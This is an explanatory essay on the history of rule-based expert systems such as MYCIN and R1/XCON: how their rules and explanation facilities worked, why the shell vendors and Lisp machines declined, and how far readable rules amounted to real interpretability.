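# Why rule-based expert systems fell out of use despite being readable

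## How a rule-based expert system worked and what made it readable

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to particular cases. The rules read much like English, so a doctor or an engineer could judge whether a rule was right. Researchers at American universities built the best-known early systems in the 1970s, and companies bought and built them in the 1980s. Most of the early commercial systems went out of use within a few years, so their history is a useful test of the common claim that people keep using the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they understand and abandon those they can't.

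The people who built these programs wanted them to be understood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by the builders of one early system, defines an expert system as an AI program that gives expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that can easily take in new knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, pointed out that the word "expert" implies narrowness as well as competence, and that a system often succeeded because its task was so narrow.

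MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. It asked the physician questions at a terminal, then listed the organisms probably responsible and recommended drugs. It had about 500 rules covering about 100 causes of infection, according to *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005).

The other is R1, later known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose their own components, so nearly every order was unique. R1 checked each order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing the technician where everything went. Digital had already tried and failed to write such a program by ordinary means. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott attributed the failure to the amount of knowledge the task takes. Digital's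 manufacturing staff used R1 regularly from January 1980. R1 had 772 rules that year and thousands later.

### Rules, working memory and the inference engine

A rule has one or more conditions, and an action or conclusion that follows when they all hold. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of MYCIN's shorter rules, Rule 9. Under this rule, if the organism's gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups) is negative and the organism is round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. The rule was stored as a few lines of the programming language LISP. MYCIN produced the English by filling in a template for each of the 60 or so building blocks that its developers used to write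 rules.

The knowledge base consists of the rules and standing facts, such as R1's descriptions of 420 computer components, and stays the same from one case to the next. A separate store, the working memory, holds what the program currently treats as true of the case. R1's working memory was empty at the start of a job and filled with the components on the order, the partial layouts so far and a marker for the current subtask.

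The inference engine is the general program that applies the rules to working memory. In R1 it ran a loop that McDermott (1980) called the recognize-act cycle. The engine finds the rules whose conditions all hold in working memory, picks one, and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, which may change which rules apply, so the engine starts again. The loop ends when no rule applies or when an action stops it.

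A rule can affect other rules only by leaving something in working memory that matches their conditions; it never calls them by name. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, regarded this as perhaps the most fundamental feature of the approach. It lets an author write a rule as a separate piece of knowledge and add it without editing the rest. In a conventional program, someone who adds a procedure also has to decide where the existing code should call it.

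An engine can work through rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the known facts. If A is true, one rule leads from A to B, and another leads from B to C, the engine concludes C. R1 worked this way because an order is a set of facts and the program had to work out what followed from them. Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. MYCIN's usual question was the identity of an organism. Rule 3 could help identify it but required the organism's broader category, so the category became the new goal. Rule 37 could determine the category but required information about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so MYCIN asked the physician. A backward-chaining program therefore asks only for information that some rule needs for the current goal.

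Often several rules are eligible at once, and the engine must choose among them, a step called conflict resolution. Davis and King list several methods: following a fixed ranking of the rules or of the data, consulting a separate table of precedence, preferring the most specific rule, or preferring whatever is most recent. MYCIN mostly avoided the choice. Because a physician wants all the evidence weighed, its engine generally ran every rule that bore on the current goal and combined the results. R1 could not run every eligible rule, because putting a circuit board in a slot uses up the slot.

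The engine contains nothing about medicine or computer engineering, so a developer can remove the domain knowledge and offer the rest as a product. Buyers then add their own rules to this product, which is called a shell. The Stanford group made a shell called EMYCIN from MYCIN, and software companies sold others, including Nexpert, which ran on the Apple Macintosh and the IBM PC.

A knowledge engineer interviews experts and writes what they know as rules, either in an existing shell or in a system built from scratch. In the Stanford group's description, knowledge engineers help experts build a system that other people later use. McDermott was the knowledge engineer for R1. In a shorter paper, also titled *R1* (1980), McDermott describes five or six days of tuition in the basics and repeated readings of two manuals, followed by a first version that could handle only the simplest orders. Digital's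 specialists then looked at the output and pointed out mistakes. For each mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed the rule or split it in two.

### A small configurator, worked by hand

Three rules about a cabinet that holds circuit boards are enough to show how the loop works. One kind of board, a controller, runs a disk drive. Another, a tape interface, connects a tape drive.

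- Rule A: IF a disk drive is on the order, AND no controller is on the order, THEN add a controller to the order.
- Rule B: IF a disk drive is on the order, AND an unplaced controller is on the order, AND cabinet 1 has a free slot, THEN put the controller in that slot.
- Rule C: IF an unplaced tape interface is on the order, AND cabinet 1 has a free slot, THEN put the tape interface in that slot.

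When more than one rule is eligible, this toy engine fires the one with the most conditions. If two rules tie, it fires the one that comes earlier in the list. Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a tape interface but forgets the controller, and cabinet 1 has one free slot.

| Cycle | Working memory at the start | Eligible rules (conditions) | Rule fired | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
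| 1 | Disk drive; unplaced tape interface; one free slot | A (2), C (2) | A, earlier in the list | Controller now on the order |
| 2 | Disk drive; unplaced tape interface; unplaced controller; one free slot | B (3), C (2) | B, more conditions | Controller now in cabinet 1 |
| 3 | Disk drive; unplaced tape interface; controller in cabinet 1; no free slot | None | None | Engine stops |

The disk drive gets its controller, and no slot is left for the tape interface. Anyone can check the table line by line, and each of the three rules is easy to understand. But Rules B and C both use the same slot, and neither mentions the other. The controller got the slot because of how the engine chooses between rules, which is not written in any of them.

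The order of the rules in the list also matters. If Rule C is listed above Rule A, with the wording of both unchanged, the tie in the first cycle goes to Rule C and the tape interface takes the only slot. Rule A then adds a controller, but Rule B cannot place it because no slot is free, so the customer gets a disk drive that will not work.

R1 was much more elaborate than this toy, but its engine used a similar preference, which McDermott called the special case strategy. When two eligible rules matched overlapping facts, and one matched everything the other did and more, the engine chose the more specific rule, on the assumption that somebody had written it for exactly that situation. Counting conditions, as the toy does, is a cruder version of the same idea. If the boards did not fit, even after R1 had tried less than ideal arrangements, it added another box to the order and tried again.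 McDermott reported that in a test on 50 real orders, which averaged 90 components each, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order. A full trace of one such order would run to more than a thousand lines like the three above.

### What the user saw on typing WHY or HOW

MYCIN's builders made the trace accessible to users because they expected that experts, and non-experts seeking advice, would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. Scott and colleagues open their chapter with this claim. The program recorded each consultation as a tree of goals, including the rules it had tried for each goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. A physician could query this record with two short commands.

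Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY instead of answering. In one printed consultation, the fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN first restates the request as asking why it is important to know this, then gives its goal, which is to determine the category of the organism. It then prints Rule 37 in English, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a large family of gut bacteria.

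Typing WHY a second time moves one step up the tree. The screen now shows Rule 3, which links the organism's category to its identity, because the program needs the category to determine the identity. Typing HOW moves down the tree. Each line of an answer is numbered, and the physician can type HOW with a line's number to learn where that item came from. For the claim about oxygen, the reply cites Rule 27 and the certainty factors it produced. For the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the physician answered.

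After the consultation, a larger question-answering program accepted questions in ordinary English, within limits. A physician could ask whether MYCIN had considered a particular organism, or why it had ruled one out. The answer was always a trace explanation, a list of the rules that the program had used or had failed to use. According to Scott and colleagues, printing the rules was enough as long as they adequately showed why the program had acted as it did.

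Commercial shells adopted the idea. *Knowledge Based Systems*, an overview of the field, shows a chemical plant operator using the Nexpert shell to deal with an alarm. When the system asks for information, the operator can click a "why?" button to see the rule that needs it.

### Four things that "readable" can mean

People who called these systems readable or transparent usually meant one of at least four different properties.

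From here on, readability means that a person can read a single rule and understand it. MYCIN's rules were readable in this sense, which was part of the reason the project had chosen rules. The group had first considered storing medical knowledge as a network of linked facts, modelled on a program that answered questions about the geography of South America. The two physicians supplying the knowledge, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found rules easier to understand, and could follow and criticise the lines of reasoning that chains of rules produced.

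A person may also be able to trace a single decision, during or after the fact, as MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands allowed. This requires the program to keep a record of what it did, in addition to having readable rules, and it explains only the case at hand. The physician in the example learns why MYCIN needs information about the hospital in this case, but not what it would do with the next patient.

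Predicting what the whole system will do on cases nobody has run yet is much harder. Davis and King, who otherwise recommended the method, wrote that even for simple tasks the step-by-step behaviour of such a system "is often rather opaque". Their example is a set of five rules, by the researcher Donald Waterman, for adding two single-digit numbers. Beside it they print a five-line conventional procedure that is easy to follow, though the comparison is not quite fair because the rules also store each answer for next time. To follow the rules, a reader has to keep track of everything in working memory and go through the entire rule set again at every cycle. Moving the fifth rule to the top of the list stops the system from adding at all.

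R1 had an example of the same difficulty. Each subtask, such as filling a cabinet, had a rule that ended it, and the rule's only conditions were that the subtask was the current one and was active. The rule fired only when nothing else was left to do, because it was the most general rule in its group and the engine always chose more specific ones first. A reader who did not know about conflict resolution would understand every word of the rule but think it ended each subtask as soon as it began.

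Only this third property should be called interpretability. A system has it if a person can understand how the whole system reaches its outputs and can predict what it will do. Opacity is the lack of interpretability, whatever the cause. Some rule-based systems were more interpretable than others. Davis and King thought that backward chaining of the kind MYCIN used was the easiest to follow, because it resembles one way in which people reason, and that forward chaining with an elaborate method of conflict resolution was harder. They also observed that the behaviour of conventional code may be fairly clear while the knowledge behind it is buried in the procedures.

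Finally, a system may state the reason behind a rule, so that a reader learns why the conclusion follows from the conditions. Rules generally left this out. Davis and King describe a class of MYCIN rules of the form: if A seems to be true, and B seems to be true, then that is more evidence for A. The first condition was included because B was very rare, and a physician would have found it odd to be asked about B unless there was already some suspicion of A. A reader could not learn this from the rule, where the condition looks pointless. The medical reasons were missing as well. Bobrow and colleagues noted that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the links from data to diagnosis in such rules condense an underlying picture of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them.

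People who remember expert systems as understandable AI mostly mean that anyone in the trade could read the rules and the user could trace the decisions. Many of the systems had both properties, and their owners stopped using them anyway. Either keeping a system in use takes other kinds of understanding, or the owners gave these systems up for reasons unrelated to understanding.

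## What ended: the vendors, the installed systems and the name

Histories of expert systems tend to treat three events as one. The companies that sold shells and the special computers to run them got into trouble mostly between 1987 and 1993. Customers stopped using many of the systems they had installed, and the main survey of this covers 1987 to 1992. The name "expert system" faded from research paper titles by about 1989 and from books and general writing during the 1990s.

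The vendors, the installed systems and the name came to an end in overlapping periods, but a customer could keep running a program after its supplier went bankrupt, or drop it while the supplier was doing well. The installed systems are the best evidence on whether understanding mattered, because only they had users who may or may not have understood them. The vendors come first here because people often cite their failure as proof that the technology failed.

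### Forecasts and sales

Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprints a forecast from 1985, near the peak of the enthusiasm. It predicted that between 1985 and 1990 expert-system sales would grow from $74 million to $810 million, sales of computers built for AI from $364 million to $1,570 million, and the whole AI market, excluding government contracts, from $719 million to $4,245 million. Gaines recalls that the main international AI conference of 1985 drew over 7,500 people and felt like a rock concert.

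In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI start-ups, Phillips (1999) found that other forecasts, made in 1986 for the 1990 market, ranged from $2 billion (the magazine *Financial World*) to $12 billion (the consultants Arthur D. Little). Actual revenue was around $400 million, roughly a tenth of the 1985 forecast.

These figures show that the forecasts were far too high, but they are too unreliable to show much more. The $719 million figure for 1985 and the $400 million figure for 1990 probably cover different things, so they are weak evidence that the market shrank by almost half. For 1985, the forecast includes $364 million of AI computers, while Phillips puts the whole market for Lisp machines, computers designed for the main AI programming language, at $85 million. Phillips also warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. A trade newsletter's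 market review, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), used a method it describes as "less than scientific", which was largely to ask the vendors how much they had sold.

Investors had paid share prices that assumed rapid growth. Teknowledge, a shell maker, went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annual operating earnings, and shares in its rival IntelliCorp traded that year at about 50 times projected earnings. At those prices, investors would count a company with merely steady profits as a failure. Some people in the trade expected the disappointment. INPUT (1985), a market research report, cited Ada Lovelace's remark about Charles Babbage's analytical engine that people first overrate such inventions and then undervalue them. The report treated it as certain that expert systems would follow the same pattern, and left open only how far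 along they were.

### Why empty shells sold badly

Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group led the shell business, and the press called them the Gang of Four. Stanford researchers founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and John McDermott, who wrote R1, co-founded Carnegie Group.

After a company bought a shell, its own staff had to choose a suitable task, interview the experts, write and test the rules, and connect the result to the company's databases. Connecting it was especially hard if the shell was written in Lisp, because few corporate programmers knew the language and those who did were expensive. The price of the shell covered none of this work. In *Implications for AI Research*, a conference paper that compares the expert-systems boom with the present one in large language models, Senator (2026) points out that acquiring and representing the knowledge was the major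 cost of an expert system.

Teknowledge's standard demonstration, a Wine Advisor that chose a wine to go with a meal, gave little idea of the work that remained. *AI memories*, a recollection on Software Memories by someone who had helped Teknowledge raise money, puts the number of rules at about 40. The writer suggested a more serious demonstration, but the company said it lacked the resources. In hindsight, the writer thought this should have been a stronger warning of how difficult the technology was to use.

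Many customers could not finish building their expert systems, so the vendors did it for them. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge made half its sales from services and only a quarter from software. Custom applications brought in 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986 and still brought in 70% in 1990. Inference's consulting unit earned all of the company's profit between 1988 and 1990. Consulting revenue grows only as fast as a firm hires people. Venture capitalists had backed these companies expecting them to sell software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and they pressed for more products.

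The price of an empty shell was also falling. IntelliCorp's shell, KEE, cost $60,000, and Teknowledge undercut it with M.1 at $12,000. By 1988 Paperback Software was taking sales from Teknowledge with a $99 shell. Teknowledge had a more powerful product, S.1, but it was incompatible with M.1, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the whole system.

Senator plausibly concludes that the market wanted "vertical" systems, already filled with the knowledge of one trade, but at least two companies sold such systems and did badly. Palladian began selling its Financial Advisor in August 1985 for $95,000. It contained what professors at MIT's management school knew about evaluating large investments. In 1987 Palladian brought out a manufacturing planner at $136,000 a copy, then sold the product outright to Carnegie Group later that year for $30,000. The company closed in May 1989. Phil Cooper,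 its founder, told Phillips that Palladian had been too tied to Lisp and that its price was a problem.

Applied Expert Systems sold PlanPower, a financial-planning system that worked, and Travelers Insurance was a large customer. Then changes in US tax law eliminated the tax shelters that Travelers had been creating. Travelers left that business, and Applied Expert Systems' annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day.

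An expert system sold with its knowledge already included still needed enough customers, and it had to run on computers they were willing to buy. The company Inference eventually met both conditions with a call-centre program that was easy to install and maintain, and it sold well enough for the company to go public in 1995. Gensym, founded in 1986 to build expert systems for controlling industrial processes, had annual revenue of about $35 million by the late 1990s.

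All four companies in the Gang of Four still existed when Phillips wrote in 1999, either independently or inside a larger company, but general-purpose shells were no longer their main business. The table combines Phillips's histories with later dates from Senator and adds the two leading makers of Lisp machines.

| Company | Founded | Main product | When trouble showed | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
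| Teknowledge | 1981 | M.1 and S.1 (shells) | Lost $10 million on $14 million of revenue in 1988 | Merged around the end of 1988; profitable again by the end of 1994; stopped operating in 2007–2010 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE (shell) | No profitable year after 1989, as of 1999 | Moved to other business software; sold its assets in 2019 |
| Inference | 1979 | ART (shell) | Only its consulting made money in 1988–1990 | Moved to call-centre software; acquired in 1999 |
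| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft (shell) | Had never made a profit by 1989 | Profitable in the early 1990s; the British firm Logica bought it in 1998 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) | 1980 | Lisp machines | Losing market share by 1985 | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Symbolics | 1980 | Lisp machines | Running out of new customers by 1987 | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993; survived in a small way |

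### How general workstations undercut Lisp machines

Lisp gave programmers unusual freedom to change programs and data as they worked, and most AI researchers used it. It ran slowly on ordinary computers, partly because each item of data carried a tag for its type. Large Lisp programs also needed more memory than the machines of the early 1970s could handle. By 1974, Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, at MIT's AI laboratory, had a prototype of a computer built specifically for Lisp. Greenblatt helped found LMI to sell the design, and Knight joined its competitor Symbolics. In its first year, LMI sold about a dozen machines at $100,000 each.

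A specialised computer can sell at a high price only while it does its job much better than a general-purpose computer. The number of transistors on general-purpose chips was doubling about every eighteen months, and their makers had larger research budgets and far more customers. Symbolics had to improve at the same rate with less money. The price of its machines fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. Programmers were, by Phillips's account, much more productive on a Symbolics machine than on a Sun Microsystems workstation, but the Symbolics machine cost about twice as much. The Sun looked competitive on paper, and a buyer could add Lisp software to it.

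Vendors then moved their expert-system shells from Lisp machines to more common computers. At the end of 1985, Teknowledge announced that it would drop Lisp for C, a language common in industry. The announcement upset much of the AI community. IntelliCorp's KEE at first ran only on Lisp machines from Symbolics and Xerox, but the company adapted it for Sun workstations and, in 1988, for powerful personal computers. By 1989, Inference's ART ran on personal computers, IBM mainframes and Digital's VAX. Computing departments preferred to deal with one or two hardware suppliers and to keep new programs close to their existing data. Once they could get the same shell for a computer they already owned, they had little reason to buy a Lisp machine.

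In 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it. By 1987, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. LMI filed for bankruptcy that April. Xerox moved its AI business into a new company in 1988, but shut it down in 1989 and took the products back. Texas Instruments discontinued its Lisp machine in early 1991. Symbolics lasted until 1993, with the added burden of ten-year leases it had signed in 1986 for offices it turned out not to need.

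The choice of hardware could keep an expert system out of use, even though its rules were just as readable on a Sun as on a Symbolics machine. NASA chose the ART shell for a space shuttle program, but the equipment rules in its control centre did not allow a Lisp machine. NASA wrote its own version of the shell, called CLIPS, and began licensing it cheaply to industry. A customer without NASA's programmers would have had to rewrite the rules for another shell or go without the system.

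### The loss of military money

The US government had sponsored AI research and been a large customer for its products. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government-backed plan to lead the world in AI. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the initiative was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case.

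Much of the money reached the vendors indirectly. Phillips reports that the programme gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI, and that this created an artificial market for AI tools and drove the early success of all four shell makers. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders then moved the agency's computing research towards fast numerical calculation.

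The cuts made the slump worse, but the vendors were already weak. In 1985 Teknowledge was depending on services, and LMI had gone five years without a profit. The effects lasted well beyond the cuts of the late 1980s. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which brought in 40% of its revenue, and dismissed a fifth of its staff. Inference had fewer government customers, which helped it when the cuts came. It had struggled to win DARPA contracts because its founders came from outside the leading university laboratories, so it had looked for private customers instead. For American Express it built Authorizer's Assistant, which helped the company decide whether to approve credit-card purchases and returned between 45% and 67% a year from higher productivity alone.

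### Relational databases, sold at the same time

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both technologies started from bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and industry built impressive prototypes, and new companies with university connections sold the software as a general platform. Pioneers of both technologies won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

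The database companies had similar origins, so it is hard to blame the usual weaknesses of start-ups with academic founders. Haigh attributes the difference to most customers' inability to develop the skills to use expert-system software well. They had bought it to depend less on scarce experts, then found that they had to hire new ones to maintain it. Digital, the best-known user, needed dozens of technical staff for this, which few other companies could afford.

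Haigh's comparison also suggests that the problem with shells was getting the knowledge to fill them. A relational database also arrives empty, but its buyer already has the contents, such as orders, accounts and personnel files, on paper or in older programs, and has clerks who add to them every day. Much of the knowledge for an expert system existed only in the heads of a few specialists. Someone had to get it out before the software was any use, and then keep it up to date. The readability of the rules is not part of Haigh's explanation.

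### What became of the installed systems

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours or less. These records show only that each system was working when somebody wrote about it.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications that covered the first wave of systems from the early and mid-1980s. Gill located an important subset of these systems by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most were no longer used or their owners had formally abandoned them. About a third were still thriving.

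Gill then looked for the reasons, using both statistics and the histories of individual systems. The short lives of many systems did not come from a failure to meet their technical or economic objectives. The most important causes appeared to be managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep its developers.
- The change from developing the system to maintaining it went badly.
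- The organisation's priorities shifted.

*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises Gill's practical lessons. According to Gill, managers should fit the system to the firm's business and computing plans, understand the task it will perform, recognise its legal implications, learn what users expect and worry about, and manage the developers.

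The survey is the best evidence on how the first commercial systems fared, but it has two weaknesses. The catalogue listed only systems that had got far enough for somebody to call them commercial applications. Phillips thought that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s ever went into use, so the share of all projects that survived must have been well below a third. Gill could also ask only about systems that somebody still remembered. If a system was gone and its developers had left, there may have been no one to answer the phone, which would make the survival rate look higher than it was.

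The reported reasons for disuse depend on what owners remembered and were willing to say. A manager may find it easier to say that priorities changed than that the program had never been much good. The developers, who knew most about the technical faults, may have left. Some of the listed causes could also be partly technical. For example, a handover to maintenance can go wrong because of bad planning or because nobody can safely change the rules.

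These were also early adopters, who bought when shells were expensive and tied to unusual computers. Later buyers could start with a cheap shell on a personal computer. The figures also don't include how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992. Companies replace software all the time, so without that comparison it is hard to know how unusual the losses were.

Even with these doubts, the survey rules out bad advice and financial losses as the main reasons owners dropped their systems. If they had been, Gill should have found many more systems that had missed their objectives. Respondents would have to have misremembered a great many failures to reverse that result.

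Expert systems were rare only partly because companies had abandoned them. Most companies that were not using one had probably never adopted one. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of organisations in the UK, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

### Did anyone blame opacity?

Gill's main causes do not include opacity. The closest is lack of acceptance by users, which opacity could well have contributed to. According to Phillips, designers learned early that users distrusted systems that gave results without explaining them. If a company's staff ignored a system because it explained its results poorly, this could be recorded in a survey simply as lack of acceptance.

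But users had other reasons to distrust a program. Some financial planners were wary of PlanPower's decisions because they feared it would take their jobs, and a better explanation would not have removed that fear. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, recommend shaping users' attitudes and expectations, choosing the right experts, understanding how the system will change users' jobs, being more selective about shells, and matching the method to the problem. They do not list clearer explanations separately, though these may help with users' attitudes.

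Nurminen and colleagues cite a 1992 field survey by Stylianou, Madey and Smith, in which users of shells ranked an explanation facility among the most critical features, along with links to databases and the ability to embed the shell in other programs. Commercial shells commonly offered explanations, but their links to other software were often poor. Explanations could therefore have mattered a great deal to users and still have had little effect on which systems lasted.

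Nurminen and colleagues also followed eight systems that they had helped to develop at Nokia, the Finnish telecommunications company, from the late 1980s. They chose only successful applications, so their sample can't show how common success was. But because they had worked on the systems, they could explain in some detail why people stopped using them.

DXCON, which worked out the equipment for telephone exchanges, was widely used for several years and helped with several hundred deliveries. Nokia kept using it even though some operations took half an hour, and stopped only when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to its business. CabCon, a system for designing cables, stayed in limited and mainly experimental use until 1996. Its rules could not produce enough kinds of cable, and it had no graphical display, so users found its proposed designs clumsy to correct.

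The closest thing to a complaint about opacity concerned RFT, a system that helped engineers design radio circuits. The engineers needed several separate programs with awkward commands, so the developers wrote a layer of rules that operated these programs behind a familiar circuit diagram. Each rule may have been readable, but the layer hid details of the programs, and the developers found that hiding too many confused the users. However, one reason the complete system never reached many users was that it was written in Lisp and needed an expensive workstation. The graphical part, rewritten for Microsoft Windows, was still in use when Nurminen and colleagues wrote about it.

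Opacity may have harmed the people who maintained the systems more than those who consulted them. Software Memories lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a collection of rules among the technical reasons the industry failed. If maintainers could read every rule but still could not predict what a change would do, the system was not interpretable in the way they needed. This may have caused some of the failed handovers in Gill's survey, but the survey does not separate it from poor planning or the loss of staff.

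### How the name disappeared

The decline appeared late in books. Gaines counted titles in the catalogue of a university library with a strong AI collection. Titles containing "expert systems" increased fastest between 1986 and 1992, and few new ones appeared after that, while titles containing "artificial intelligence" were still increasing in 1999. Haigh discusses a Google Ngram chart based on a much larger sample of English text. In that chart, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s. Use of both terms fell steeply in the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster.

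Researchers dropped the term "expert system" earlier. Senator counted titles at the main American AI conference, where eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in the title in 1980 and nine in 1982. From 1989 to 1996, "expert systems" did not appear in its titles. The word "expert" lasted longer at a separate conference, started in 1989, for applications already in use. The percentages below come from Senator's counts.

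| Year | Papers on deployed applications | Titles with "expert" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 22% |

The word clearly did not disappear all at once. It appeared in 29% of titles over the first three years and 19% over the next five, though with so few papers, a handful of titles can noticeably change a year's figure. People who built working systems were still describing them this way years after papers at the research conference had largely stopped doing so.

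Paper titles are also a poor measure of how many systems existed. In 1982, when the term was fashionable, only four of the 23 papers that described applications at the research conference had "expert" in the title. Some sellers later had reason to avoid the term. By 1999 the founder of Rule Machines was telling managers that the "business rules" they could add to their software were not expert systems, although the idea owed a good deal to them.

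The Yale researcher Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who wrote R1) had foreseen the renaming in 1984. At a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", he described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, every start-up failed, large companies lost interest, research money disappeared and everybody then hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". Haigh thinks events followed the description closely, though some start-ups survived and some companies remained interested.

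Senator still attributes the decline largely to technical limits, and does not list opacity among the causes. In this account, people came to see expert systems as a failed technology once they understood that the systems were brittle (unreliable at or beyond the limits of their knowledge), had no common sense, could not learn, handled uncertain information badly, and cost a lot to build and maintain. Senator adds that some projects failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software, and that many systems dealt with only a small part of a professional's job, such as diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's day.

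Most of these limits were real, and they may well explain why companies and research agencies stopped starting new projects. They are a less convincing explanation for why the systems in Gill's survey fell out of use, because many of those had already met their technical and economic objectives.

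## What the rules and explanations could and could not show a reader

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project at Stanford in 1975, studied the system's rules closely because he wanted to teach with them. He later wrote GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students from those rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey recalls his surprise at finding "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". The job had looked straightforward because experts had supplied the rules, and MYCIN could already print them in English and answer questions about its own reasoning.

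MYCIN made it easy for a reader to understand a single rule or trace a single decision, but hard to predict what the whole system would do or learn why a rule was right. Clancey's analysis shows why in some detail.

### A clear rule with its reason left out

One of the simplest rules, about the antibiotic tetracycline, puzzled Clancey most: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why this rule, which the essay gave with an age of 7, was so hard to understand. Clancey knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

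MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in a child's developing bones and stains the permanent teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about these effects. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can tell when to break it, such as when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth would be the lesser harm. Someone who has only the rule has no basis for making that decision.

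The experts could reasonably leave out the steps linking tetracycline to blackened teeth, because those steps are the same for every patient and a program that only has to choose a drug can skip them. An author who starts adding reasons also has no obvious place to stop. Clancey points out that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. How much a reader learns from a rule depends a good deal on what the reader already knows. Most people are satisfied when they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why nobody wants black teeth, and a specialist in infections needs no explanation.

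Some individual rules were hard to read. Rule 500 was for interpreting the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid. It was a table that divided the values into five ranges and listed, for each range, certainty factors for or against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert's version was much shorter. A value below 40 suggested a virus, and a value above 100 suggested bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Clancey thought a physician new to MYCIN would need an explanation of why the table was correct before trying to change it.

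In rules about causes, certainty factors generally combined the strength of the evidence for an organism with the importance of considering that organism when choosing treatment. A reader who saw a factor of 0.4 could not tell from the rule whether the organism was a fairly likely cause or a less likely one that would be dangerous to miss.

### How the order of conditions controlled the questions

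MYCIN's Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and meningitis. Two of its conditions are that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition was there to prevent an unnecessary question, but a reader could easily conclude that the medical link holds only in adults. MYCIN checked conditions in order, so for a three-year-old it would fail the rule on age and never ask about alcoholism. If an author swapped the two conditions, the rule would be logically equivalent, but MYCIN would ask whether young children were alcoholics.

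Clancey called conditions of this kind screening clauses. The rule language had no way to mark them, so they looked exactly like medical evidence.

The first three conditions of the same rule controlled the order of MYCIN's reasoning. They required that the infection was meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence was available, and that the meningitis was bacterial. Many other rules began in the same way. Because MYCIN worked through the conditions in order, it established whether the patient had meningitis, then what type, before it considered particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible way to diagnose, and teachers of medicine recommend it. But no rule stated this plan. It was implicit in the order in which the rule writers had listed the conditions, so MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before the question of bacteria.

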